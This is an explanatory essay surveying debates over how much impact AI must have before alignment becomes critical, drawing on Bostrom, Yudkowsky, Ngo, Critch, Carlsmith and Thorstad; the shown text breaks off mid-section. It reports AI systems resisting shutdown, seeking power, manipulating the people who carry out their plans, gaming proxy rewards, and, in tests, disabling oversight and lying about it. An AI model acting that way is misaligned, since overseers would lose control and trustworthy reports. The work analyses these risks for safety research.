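# How much impact AI must have before aligning its goals becomes critical

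## What "impact" and "alignment" mean in this question

AI alignment is the field that works on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers, or people in general, intend. A system's impact is how much of the world it can change. A chess program with a badly specified goal loses games, while the same kind of mistake in a system that runs a power grid can cause a blackout. Alignment researchers disagree about how much impact an AI system must be able to have before their work becomes a priority, and about whether AI will ever have that much.

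Some writers think alignment becomes critical once a single AI could decide humanity's future. Others think it becomes critical well before superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at virtually every cognitive task. A third group thinks limiting AI systems' access and permissions matters more than perfecting their goals. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what words mean, especially "impact", which covers several different things.

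### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines alignment as an AI's tendency to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend, what they value or the norms they follow. Which people count varies from case to case. They may be the system's developer, its users, one community or everyone in society, so a system can be aligned with its owner but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

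An AI system can be misaligned without malice or much intelligence. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended. The goal can also be wrong from the start, because developers usually have to train on a proxy objective, something measurable that stands in for what they want. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The grid system's goal would probably be wrong in this way. An operator might tell the system to minimise the cost of generating electricity and forget to value spare capacity.

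A plan is a series of steps that a system selects for their predicted outcome. Bengio and colleagues use "autonomous planning" for the ability to develop and carry out multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance. Planning makes a wrong goal more troublesome because a system that plans can look for ways around an obstacle. But a chess program also plans very well, and its plans affect only the game.

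Capability, power and impact also differ. Capability is what a system could accomplish if someone gave it the access and resources. Power is its ability to change its surroundings with the access and resources it already has. Impact is how much the world changes because of what it does. A strong model on a laptop with no internet connection has plenty of capability but very little power. A crude controller that runs an electrical grid has a lot of power despite its limited capability, though its impact may stay small for years if nothing goes wrong.

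A system's capability turns into power mostly because of the setting in which people put it, and Bengio and colleagues identify three features of that setting. Criticality is the importance of what the system can affect, and it is high for energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. Access is the channels through which the system can act, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions its operators authorise, such as running code or moving money. An AI with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity. The third camp bases much of its case on the separate argument that people should therefore worry about power rather than goals.

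The impact threshold is the level of impact above which misaligned goals would be disastrous enough to make alignment a priority. Nobody has a good way to measure it. Bengio and colleagues consider a narrower threshold, the point at which an AI becomes likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory precautions. They concede that such thresholds are still hard to assess. They add that even if everyone agreed on a threshold, capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has crossed it.

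### When an AI is "sufficiently advanced"

In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), one of the founders of the field, uses the title phrase for AI so capable that people have to begin applying alignment theory to it. He contrasts it with robotic cars. His threshold is the point at which people have to think about a machine in a qualitatively different way. It can't simply be the point at which a machine becomes harmful, because a robotic car can kill someone.

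The definition is deliberately circular as a guide to where that point lies, because "advanced" is a placeholder. Yudkowsky partly defines the term in *Advanced agent properties*, a page of Arbital, the online encyclopedia that also carried his definition. He gives two criteria: the safety methods peculiar to advanced agents become relevant, or the agent can be decisive at the scale of world events. He then lists "advanced agent properties" that might make an AI meet either criterion, such as learning domains that nobody built into it, understanding people well enough to manipulate them, or coming up with real-world strategies that nobody foresaw.

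His worked example is the off-switch. An AI will resist being switched off only if it has what he calls big-picture strategic awareness and chooses its actions by working backwards from its goals across many domains. Strategic awareness here means knowing that it is a computer, that it has an off-switch, and that its goals are less likely to be achieved once it is off. An AI that lacks either trait may still malfunction in many other ways. So each alignment problem has its own threshold, and AI may reach these thresholds at different times. Some are unrelated to human ability, while others depend on it directly, such as the point at which an AI can consider options that people would never think of.

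Yudkowsky warns that these thresholds mark the point by which a problem may already need a solution, and that the time for society to start thinking about it could be much earlier. This warning is often left out of later arguments.

In a comment under the page, an unnamed reader asked whether an AI has to meet both criteria. The reader's impression was that either should be enough, and that there should be edge cases that meet only one. The page itself includes such a case. An AI that could design proteins well enough to bootstrap molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) would have potentially "pivotal" capabilities, whatever the level of its other abilities. Yudkowsky uses "pivotal" for capabilities that could settle the course of events. The same AI might have no idea that it has an off-switch.

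The opposite case has occurred in laboratories. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine learning of the time was nowhere near resisting an off-switch. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The instruction invites this behaviour, so the result is better evidence of what the models can do than of what they tend to do. Still, people want new safety methods for this sort of behaviour, and it came from systems that Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 to pose no immediate risk of escaping human control. Those models fall short of "sufficiently advanced" if the term requires both criteria, but they arguably qualify if either is enough. A fair amount of the disagreement over whether alignment is already urgent is about which of these definitions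 to use.

Other Arbital readers interpreted the term "advanced agent" differently. One concluded that an advanced agent need not be very smart, and that "advanced" just means "can impact the world a lot". Another complained that the text is inconsistent, sometimes treating the agents to worry about as extremely powerful and sometimes placing most of the difficulty at intermediate levels, where AI beats humans at some tasks and loses to them at others. These two views resemble the later split between people who set the threshold at AI powerful enough to decide the world's future and those who set it lower.

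### Four yardsticks for impact

People measure impact in at least four ways and seldom say which one they mean, so "decisive at the scale of world events" could refer to any of several quantities.

The oldest way to measure AI's impact is by what one system can do alone. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* recounts that early arguments for concern, particularly those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, assumed a sudden jump in an AI system's capabilities. After such a jump, a single system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. Anyone using this measure can overlook the combined impact of a million mediocre systems, because none of them is powerful alone.

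Impact can also mean the combined effect of all AI systems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI (disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, job losses) weaken institutions and trust until a moderate shock causes a collapse that an undamaged society would have survived. No single system has to be remarkable for this to happen. The paper supports the accumulative hypothesis with systems analysis and scenarios rather than measurements, so it shows how disaster could happen but not how likely it is.

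Impact also depends on whether people can undo the damage. Kasirzadeh observes that writers usually separate existential risks from ordinary social ones by how far the harm reaches and whether civilisation can recover from it. An existential catastrophe means extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. By that standard, a disaster can kill a great many people without being existential. Irreversible harm can also develop slowly. In the accumulative scenario, the damage builds slowly for nearly the whole period and becomes irreversible at the end.

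Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In Kasirzadeh's example, a medical chatbot gives incorrect advice 1% of the time and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. That figure can be compared with the cost of prevention, but it has no natural threshold, and it becomes contentious when the harm is enormous and its probability is unknown.

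Aligning a system's goals can count as critical by some of these yardsticks but not by others. Suppose a company sells an AI controller for regional power grids, with the flawed goal of minimising generating costs. One cold evening it leaves too little capacity in reserve, and ten million people lose power for two days. The controller could not decide humanity's future on its own. Some patients may die, which nothing can reverse, but engineers restore the supply and society carries on. By these two yardsticks, the controller looks like a matter for ordinary engineering. But if the chance of such a blackout is 1% a year and it would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year, which would pay for a lot of work on the controller's goal.

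The remaining measure, the combined impact of AI systems, depends on how widely a system is sold. If two hundred grid operators run the same controller, they all have the same flaw, and a cold spell across a continent could trigger it in many places within hours. Hospitals, water pumps and payment systems run on electricity, so failures would spread well beyond the grids. In a bad enough case, even recovery would be in doubt. The controller's impact has grown with its sales, although its capability and goal are the same as when the company had one customer.

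### The argument from large impacts

Many people become concerned about AI safety without considering thresholds, because they expect AI to be a very big deal and so think it must be worth trying to steer. Ngo (2019) calls this the argument from large impacts. It is the last and most general of six arguments he collected, without necessarily endorsing them, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. Even someone who is very uncertain what artificial general intelligence (AI that equals humans at almost all cognitive tasks) will look like can expect it to change the world a great deal, and so can expect some value from learning how to direct that change.

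In Ngo's weak version, the arrival of such AI is at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and therefore affects the long-term future. His strong version adds that humans would become the second most intelligent species, and that the most intelligent one will end up in control unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. The strong version is a different argument because it depends on who holds power rather than on how much changes.

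AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets out the weaker reasoning. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments, so it is more likely to alter humanity's long-term course. All else equal, developments with larger effects are more worth influencing. Some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks tractable, so trying to influence it is especially likely to be worth the effort.

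The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that AI is tractable, which Ben Garfinkel had already questioned. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) grants that AI may rival the agricultural or industrial revolution but denies that the conclusion follows. It is hard to imagine what an individual early in the history of electricity, the steam engine or the wheel could have done to make it turn out lastingly and foreseeably better. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for people today would not have known where to begin. Garfinkel argues that leverage is what matters, meaning finding something that could go one way or the other and will then stay that way far into the future. Large impact may be necessary for leverage, but it is not sufficient.

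He then looked for leverage in three places. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but a mid-sized war might leave little trace after a few generations. Decisions about AI might lock in for centuries, but there are few historical examples of lock-in on that scale beyond the major religions, and even fewer where people could have predicted what would be good to lock in. Accidents with advanced systems might do permanent harm, but he found the published case about misaligned goals thin and too dependent on toy examples. He was still fairly optimistic about AI safety as a field to work in, because no other cause offered much assurance of long-term effect either, and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were then working on AI with the very long term in view.

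Ngo's reply to the Englishman, which he labels a personal guess, is that AI will develop faster than industry did, so fewer people will hold power during the transition. That should make AI's long-term effects easier to influence. He may be right, but faster development also leaves less time to notice a mistake. AI Impacts argues more convincingly that ease of influence should be weighed alongside a cause's importance, not used to rule the cause out. If AI matters a thousand times more than some other cause and is a hundred times harder to influence, working on it is still ten times as valuable.

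The same page lists reasons to distrust the numbers. It is unclear what counts as one "development", and anyone can make a development look bigger by lumping more into it. It is also unclear whether to measure AI's impact against a world with no AI or a world that stays as it is now. The rule that bigger things deserve more attention is a good reason not to spend half an hour choosing jam, but it works much less well for comparing AI with, say, better institutions, where both are vast and any one person's contribution is tiny.

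Even if the argument succeeds, it supports influencing AI in general, which might mean arms control or competition law. AI could have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution while doing exactly what its owners wanted. The case for alignment in particular also requires that the goals of AI systems could turn out either good or bad, and that bad goals would be hard to reverse.

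## The view that the threshold is a single system able to decide humanity's future

Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argue that nobody could reverse the effects of bad goals in a single AI system capable enough to achieve whatever it aims for. In their view, alignment becomes critical once such a system is possible. Weaker AI can do real harm, but they treat that as a different problem.

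### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People would depend on a superintelligence in the same way, though they have the advantage of making the first move.

The academic paper *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* reconstructs Bostrom's case as a set of premises. One is that a superintelligence would have the intellectual and physical means to take control of any resources on Earth, including people. Another is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's abilities don't determine its final goals, so a highly capable system might have a worthless goal. A third is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid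 being switched off. Together, these premises make human extinction a plausible default outcome, even if nobody builds a malicious machine.

The threshold comes from the premise about control. A system with the means to take control would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that how powerful an agent must be to do this depends on its situation. A technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, so the threshold rises as everyone else's defences improve.

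Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a ruler has to survive any counter-attack. An AI that killed nearly everyone and then broke down for lack of maintenance would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, yet its goals would have mattered enormously. Bostrom's term, read literally, therefore sets the threshold too high, and Yudkowsky's idea of a "relevant" agent fits the worry better.

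### Relevant agents

According to Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent*, an agent is relevant if it is intelligent enough to greatly change, for better or worse, how the dilemma that AI poses for humanity turns out. An agent can be irrelevant because it is too weak, or because the tasks its operators authorise would not change the overall situation, however clever the agent is.

The page's example of a relevant agent is an AI that works out which proteins fold into the shapes it needs, uses them to build nanotechnology, and shuts down other AI projects, in a way its programmers can reasonably know is safe enough to authorise. An AI that may only prove or disprove the Riemann Hypothesis (an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers) is not relevant. A system that outputs only verified proofs is also not relevant until somebody can name theorems whose truth would change humanity's situation, and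 it isn't enough to build the system and hope that someone will think of one.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* describes an even more restricted prover. It works only on theorems that people have chosen in advance. Each proof is discarded after a machine verifies it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a system would have great difficulty manipulating anyone, but nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

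Yudkowsky expects relevant agents to be hard to tame partly because of how they come about. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that practical ways of making a powerful agent tend to involve strong, general optimisation, and that an agent that became powerful some other way would probably optimise itself. To avoid both kinds of optimisation, developers would have to get a powerful AI by running known algorithms on a lot of computing power, then somehow stop it from modifying itself or building other agents.

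### The dilemma of safe or useful AI

Yudkowsky's argument that an AI can't easily be both safe and relevant starts from competition between developers. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving. Even if all the leading developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up. He concludes that building a harmless AI would not remove the danger, and compares it to building a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

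Somebody must therefore use AI to do something large enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. It can't be something people already know how to do, or they could do it now without AI. The AI's operators face opponents who are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped, so the AI has to find a plan that the operators could not have found.

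Its operators then can't check the plan properly. Yudkowsky argues that if they could foresee everything the plan would do, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field, and too weak for the job. They also can't rely on the AI having only the skill they need. He compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Any method good enough for red cars will work on blue cars too, and he expects an AI that can carry out a pivotal act to have other abilities that nobody wanted.

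The operators are running a system that could kill everybody, and they rely on its design to prevent that. Like a nuclear core, it stays stable only while someone maintains it. They have to give it the right goals, judge outputs they don't understand and keep it willing to be switched off, all successfully on the first dangerous attempt. These are the problems that restricting the AI was meant to avoid, and they all return when its task is large enough to matter.

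This reasoning depends on assumptions about politics as much as about AI. In online conversations in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly discussed gentler pivotal acts. Ngo suggested monitoring every advanced AI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. He also suggested producing evidence of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders slow AI down. Yudkowsky replied that governments would never accept enough monitoring, and that producing such compelling arguments would take superhuman manipulation, which is one of the worst tasks to give an AI whose goals are in doubt.

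His reply about evidence seems too quick. A demonstration can persuade people without manipulating them, because they can check it for themselves. But Ngo didn't pursue the point, saying he was better placed to discuss how minds work than geopolitics. As a result, the claim that only a drastic act would be enough got very little scrutiny, even though the whole dilemma depends on it.

From this dilemma, Arbital draws the open problem of proposing a limited AI that is much easier to handle than AI in general and still useful enough to resolve humanity's predicament. One approach is what Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* calls task-directed AGI, an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited goals its user sets, instead of one open-ended goal.

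*Pivotal act* describes a more specific candidate, an AI that can build nanotechnology but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. Its operators would use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate the researchers would do about 27 years of work in a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world. The open problem includes questions such as whether an AI could build an accurate brain scanner while barely modelling minds.

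### Pivotal acts and "melt all GPUs"

Arbital defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until 2021 "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, but researchers wanted a word for beneficial acts alone. The definition is deliberately strict, so curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market don't qualify. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technology would be a borderline case.

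Yudkowsky is this strict because, if any indirect benefit counted, a researcher could justify a comfortable paper on unemployed truck drivers by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. He applies the same standard to harm. If robotic cars all malfunctioned at once and ran down large numbers of pedestrians, that would be horrible, but humanity would recover, so it would fall below his threshold. The power-grid controller that blacks out a region would also fall below it.

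The page compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". This distinction is the weakest part of the definition, because eighty one-point improvements would do as much good as the single pivotal card. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* objects on similar grounds that the term artificially divides the range of possible actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. The commenter argues that complex systems mostly don't become safer that way.

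Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes "burn all GPUs", he calls it a mild overestimate. He does not propose doing it. He told Ngo that the nanomachines would have to operate in the open, in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI designing them needlessly hard to align. He has another act in mind for which he thinks the AI would be easier to align, but he won't name it because it too is outside what politicians and the public would consider. Using the GPU example instead lets him truthfully tell people who are outraged by it that he isn't planning it.

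In the comments on the transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion, a reader asked why machines that only had to recognise GPUs should be harder to align than self-driving cars. Another reader answered that the AI designing the machines is the thing to align. That is a good answer, but it leaves a larger difficulty. This camp's threshold depends on the smallest act that would be enough, and Yudkowsky has kept his own candidate private. If a much smaller act would do, a much weaker and safer AI could perform it.

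### Why an AI that only writes plans can still be dangerous

To avoid the danger, Ngo suggested a system that writes down its plans for humans to read and act on, instead of carrying them out itself. Yudkowsky replied that this changes little, because the danger comes from the search that produces the plan.

He describes planning as a search for inputs that lead to high-scoring results. The system looks for a plan *x* that makes S(R(*x*)) large, where R(*x*) is what happens in the world if someone carries out the plan and S is the score for that result. The formula does not depend on who carries out the plan, or on whether part of it works by solving an engineering problem or by misleading the engineers. If disabling the programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search for ways to make paperclips will find that option.

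Yudkowsky takes psychology out of the argument by asking people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will result in more paperclips. The machine has no desires, but it is still extremely dangerous. Likewise, if an AI designs a lethal protein, it hardly matters whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

Ngo then proposed a planner that deals only with hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system makes sense and might be somewhat less dangerous, but said that if someone describes the real world to it as a hypothetical, it becomes the dangerous planner without any internal change. Soares, who was moderating, said many listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the difference amounts to a single line of code.

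Soares later wrote his own version of the argument, in notes published with the Ngo and Yudkowsky exchange. He argues that a plan that reliably steers history to a narrow outcome must be able to correct its course when it meets obstacles. Its parts must also work together. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then those two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. He compares a coherent plan to a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects itself around mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down or change its aim are also obstacles to the plan. Soares considers it very unnatural to ask for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except those people. The mathematics of coherent choice also doesn't determine which outcome the plan should aim for.

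Ngo wondered whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought the 1% would be lethal in a system able to design nanomachines.

His argument works best for plans that people can't evaluate. Suppose a hospital asks an AI how to shorten its waiting lists. The staff can read the plan, drop the parts they dislike and stop halfway, and it may still do some good. But if the AI supplies a DNA sequence for a molecular machine that no biologist understands, having a person read it first adds almost no protection. So the safety of an AI that only writes plans depends largely on how well its readers can judge them. Yudkowsky answers that no plan simple enough to check could be pivotal, so the question again depends on how large an act the world needs.

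### How far above human level is safe?

Ngo asked how far above human level a system could get before it decided to take over, if its developers had trained it only to answer questions and understand the world.

Ngo thought AI could get quite far without strong drives. People evolved in environments where they had to survive and compete, and because the genome can't carry much knowledge, each person has to relearn nearly everything and needs strong drives to do it. Neural networks face neither condition. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing anything. Evolution has also done very little to optimise human brains for science, so Ngo expected an AI as good at science as Einstein to be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

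His test case was a theorem prover, perhaps trained by having one AI set problems for another to solve. He thought it might become far better than any human without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky conceded that his model of intelligence did not rule out a "shallow" mind that proved the ABC conjecture, a difficult claim about whole numbers, by memorising huge numbers of proof patterns and searching very deeply. He said that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once.

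But he also held that mathematicians constantly pursue goals, proving one result in order to reach another, using mental abilities that evolved for chipping hand-axes and dealing with other people. An AI that learned mathematics in a similarly general way might learn to manipulate people too. He expected this to happen more slowly with theorem proving than with most other skills. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments on it.

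Yudkowsky usually treats the difference in intelligence between a "village idiot" and "Einstein" as tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but in this case he thought it mattered. He thought an AI that reached the village idiot's general level by training only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more concerned about an AI at the Einstein level. He pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had achieved great things by thinking about more than technical subjects. Von Neumann had also developed political opinions and helped to generalise the theory of what it means to have consistent preferences.

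Ngo was willing to suppose that sufficiently deep problem-solving eventually produces real-world goals. But he thought there was probably "a lot of space" between human intelligence and the point where that happens, so AI in that range could help solve alignment before anyone built the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research is a bad task to give an AI because it involves writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He also expected the period of roughly human-level AI to last less than five years.

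Ngo suggested that developers could keep AI inside the safe range by training a system on experiments lasting hours or days, so that it would lose track of its task if it ran for a month and could not carry out a long scheme. Yudkowsky thought such limits were sensible but unreliable. He recalled that the language model TransformerXL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle about 4,000. Another tenfold increase wouldn't have surprised him.

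Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo could measure the distance they were arguing about. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could explain how he knew what he knew. Ngo complained that Yudkowsky trusted one very abstract idea too much, as he had earlier with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not expected AI to advance so far without that process. Drexler (2019) raises a related doubt in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He observes that studies of superintelligence typically picture a single rational agent, and that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision-making.

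Protein folding was the closest they came to something testable. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently solved much of that problem with little or no general intelligence. Yudkowsky didn't believe that designing nanomachines would turn out to be the same kind of problem, but he said that if it did, perhaps a successor to AlphaFold could do it just as safely.

### What later AI mathematics adds

DeepMind has since built something close to Ngo's test case. Its AlphaProof system writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, a score that would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof's method is based on that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that even a shallow prover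 would need a framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search.

A year later, general-purpose language models did better. DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, writing its answers in ordinary prose instead of Lean. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, but OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's, so that score is the developer's claim. Olympiad problems are a weaker test than research because they have known solutions.

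This is somewhat encouraging for Ngo, because AI has become extremely good at mathematics and so far nobody has shown that mathematical skill by itself made a system seek control. But Yudkowsky had already allowed for a system that proves theorems without seeking control, and Arbital's point about relevance has held up well, since none of these proofs changed humanity's situation with AI.

Developers train general-purpose language models on both mathematics and programming, so a model that is good at both may have learned each separately rather than gaining one skill from the other. Training a system on mathematics alone and testing what else it can do would settle the matter. AlphaProof comes closer to this than a general-purpose model does, but it outputs only Lean proofs, so it has little opportunity to show any other skill.

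Ngo told Yudkowsky that he would be significantly less optimistic if language models could not learn to reason without first learning to perform tasks in complex environments by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results. GPT-3 had managed some reasoning without such training. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning to make language models reason better, which counts somewhat against Ngo's position, though they have often used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, not complex environments. It may well be possible to build clever systems that only answer questions, but customers want systems that get things done, and developers are training them accordingly.

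### Pivotal processes

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act by a single AI would be enough, but he draws the opposite lesson. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that if it is so dangerous for one actor to change the world's course alone, nobody should plan to do it, and that the change could come from many institutions, each doing part of the work.

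Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on everybody, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it under their own authority.

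He thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A laboratory that plans to burn everyone else's GPUs frightens its rivals into hurrying to get there first. It also has to recruit people who are willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably worry about what those people will do to the laboratory. A shared process can change the world step by step instead of all at once.

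In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague. Other readers pointed out that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI could probably be hacked by one, and that a false alarm might mean attacking equipment in China or Russia.

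These are serious objections to the immune system, but Critch offered it only as a simplified example that he said would need many more details. They are weaker against his broader point that the number of actors involved affects how dangerous an attempt is. He claims only that trying to cooperate is safer and more practical than relying on a single laboratory, not that humanity will succeed. If he is right, an AI could be useful without being able to decide humanity's future, because it would only have to help with one part of the work, such as finding security flaws for engineers to fix. Under Arbital's strict definition, that help wouldn't qualify because it is one small contribution among many. A single system with bad goals could still be decisive, though, so Critch's objection lowers how powerful an AI has to be to help but doesn't change Yudkowsky's threshold for catastrophe.

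## The view that alignment becomes critical before superintelligence

Several writers agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that AI with bad goals could deprive humanity of its future, but think this could happen without a superintelligence or a single dominant machine. Weaker systems could do it if they were good enough at a few crucial skills, if there were enough of them, or if society had come to depend on them for most of its work. Others put the threshold much lower, arguing that the harm AI already does is reason enough to work on its goals.

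### Carlsmith's APS systems

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts the threshold at what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
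- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain by getting and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A system only has to excel at some of these tasks. An AI that beat every human hacker but wrote poor novels could be an APS system without being close to superintelligent. Carlsmith also puts less weight than earlier writers on sudden jumps in capability and on one actor dominating the world. He counts the total power that misaligned systems gain, whether it goes to one system or thousands.

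Planning and awareness matter to him because they change the kind of damage a failure does. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that plans and understands power might work against the people trying to stop it. The power-grid controller with the flawed goal is not an APS system, because it does nothing to hinder the engineers restoring the supply.

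Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe by 2070 has six premises. He gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
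| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

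He isn't certain that there will be incentives to build APS systems, because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work that seems to need one. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. But he puts the probability that alignment is difficult at only 40%, because developers need only a system that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many of the conditions in which it behaves badly. He also thinks the world could contain a trillion-dollar disaster, which would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina but still be very far from the end of human control.

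Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. He calls the numbers unstable and says his central estimate ranges from 1% to 10% depending on his mood.

Multiplying Carlsmith's original estimates for his first four premises gives about a 14% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion-dollar disaster, more than two and a half times his estimate for an existential catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a trillion dollars of damage is enough to make alignment a priority can therefore accept those four premises and ignore the rest.

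### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the premises that alignment is difficult and that AI systems will seek power both rely on instrumental convergence. Its defenders often show only that power would help with many goals. They also need to show that AI systems with those goals would pursue power, and would do so to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

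Thorstad thinks the argument requires severe misalignment, such as an AI that barely minds human disempowerment, or one that values some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. Showing that AI will be misaligned to some degree is not enough, because an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one of his examples, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that such simple agents reveal much about systems that have learned from a vast amount of human writing. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and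 gave sensible moral reasons.

This experiment shows that the model could identify the right answer. It is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools and a goal to pursue, especially since other models, told to achieve a goal no matter what, have disabled simulated oversight. Thorstad's distinction is still a good one, because someone who thinks AI will take over has to explain why it would choose to, beyond saying that power is useful.

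### When would an AI choose to seek power?

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith similarly criticizes his own earlier work for leaving instrumental convergence too vague. He now lists conditions an AI must meet before people should expect it to "go rogue", his term for seeking power in unintended and harmful ways.

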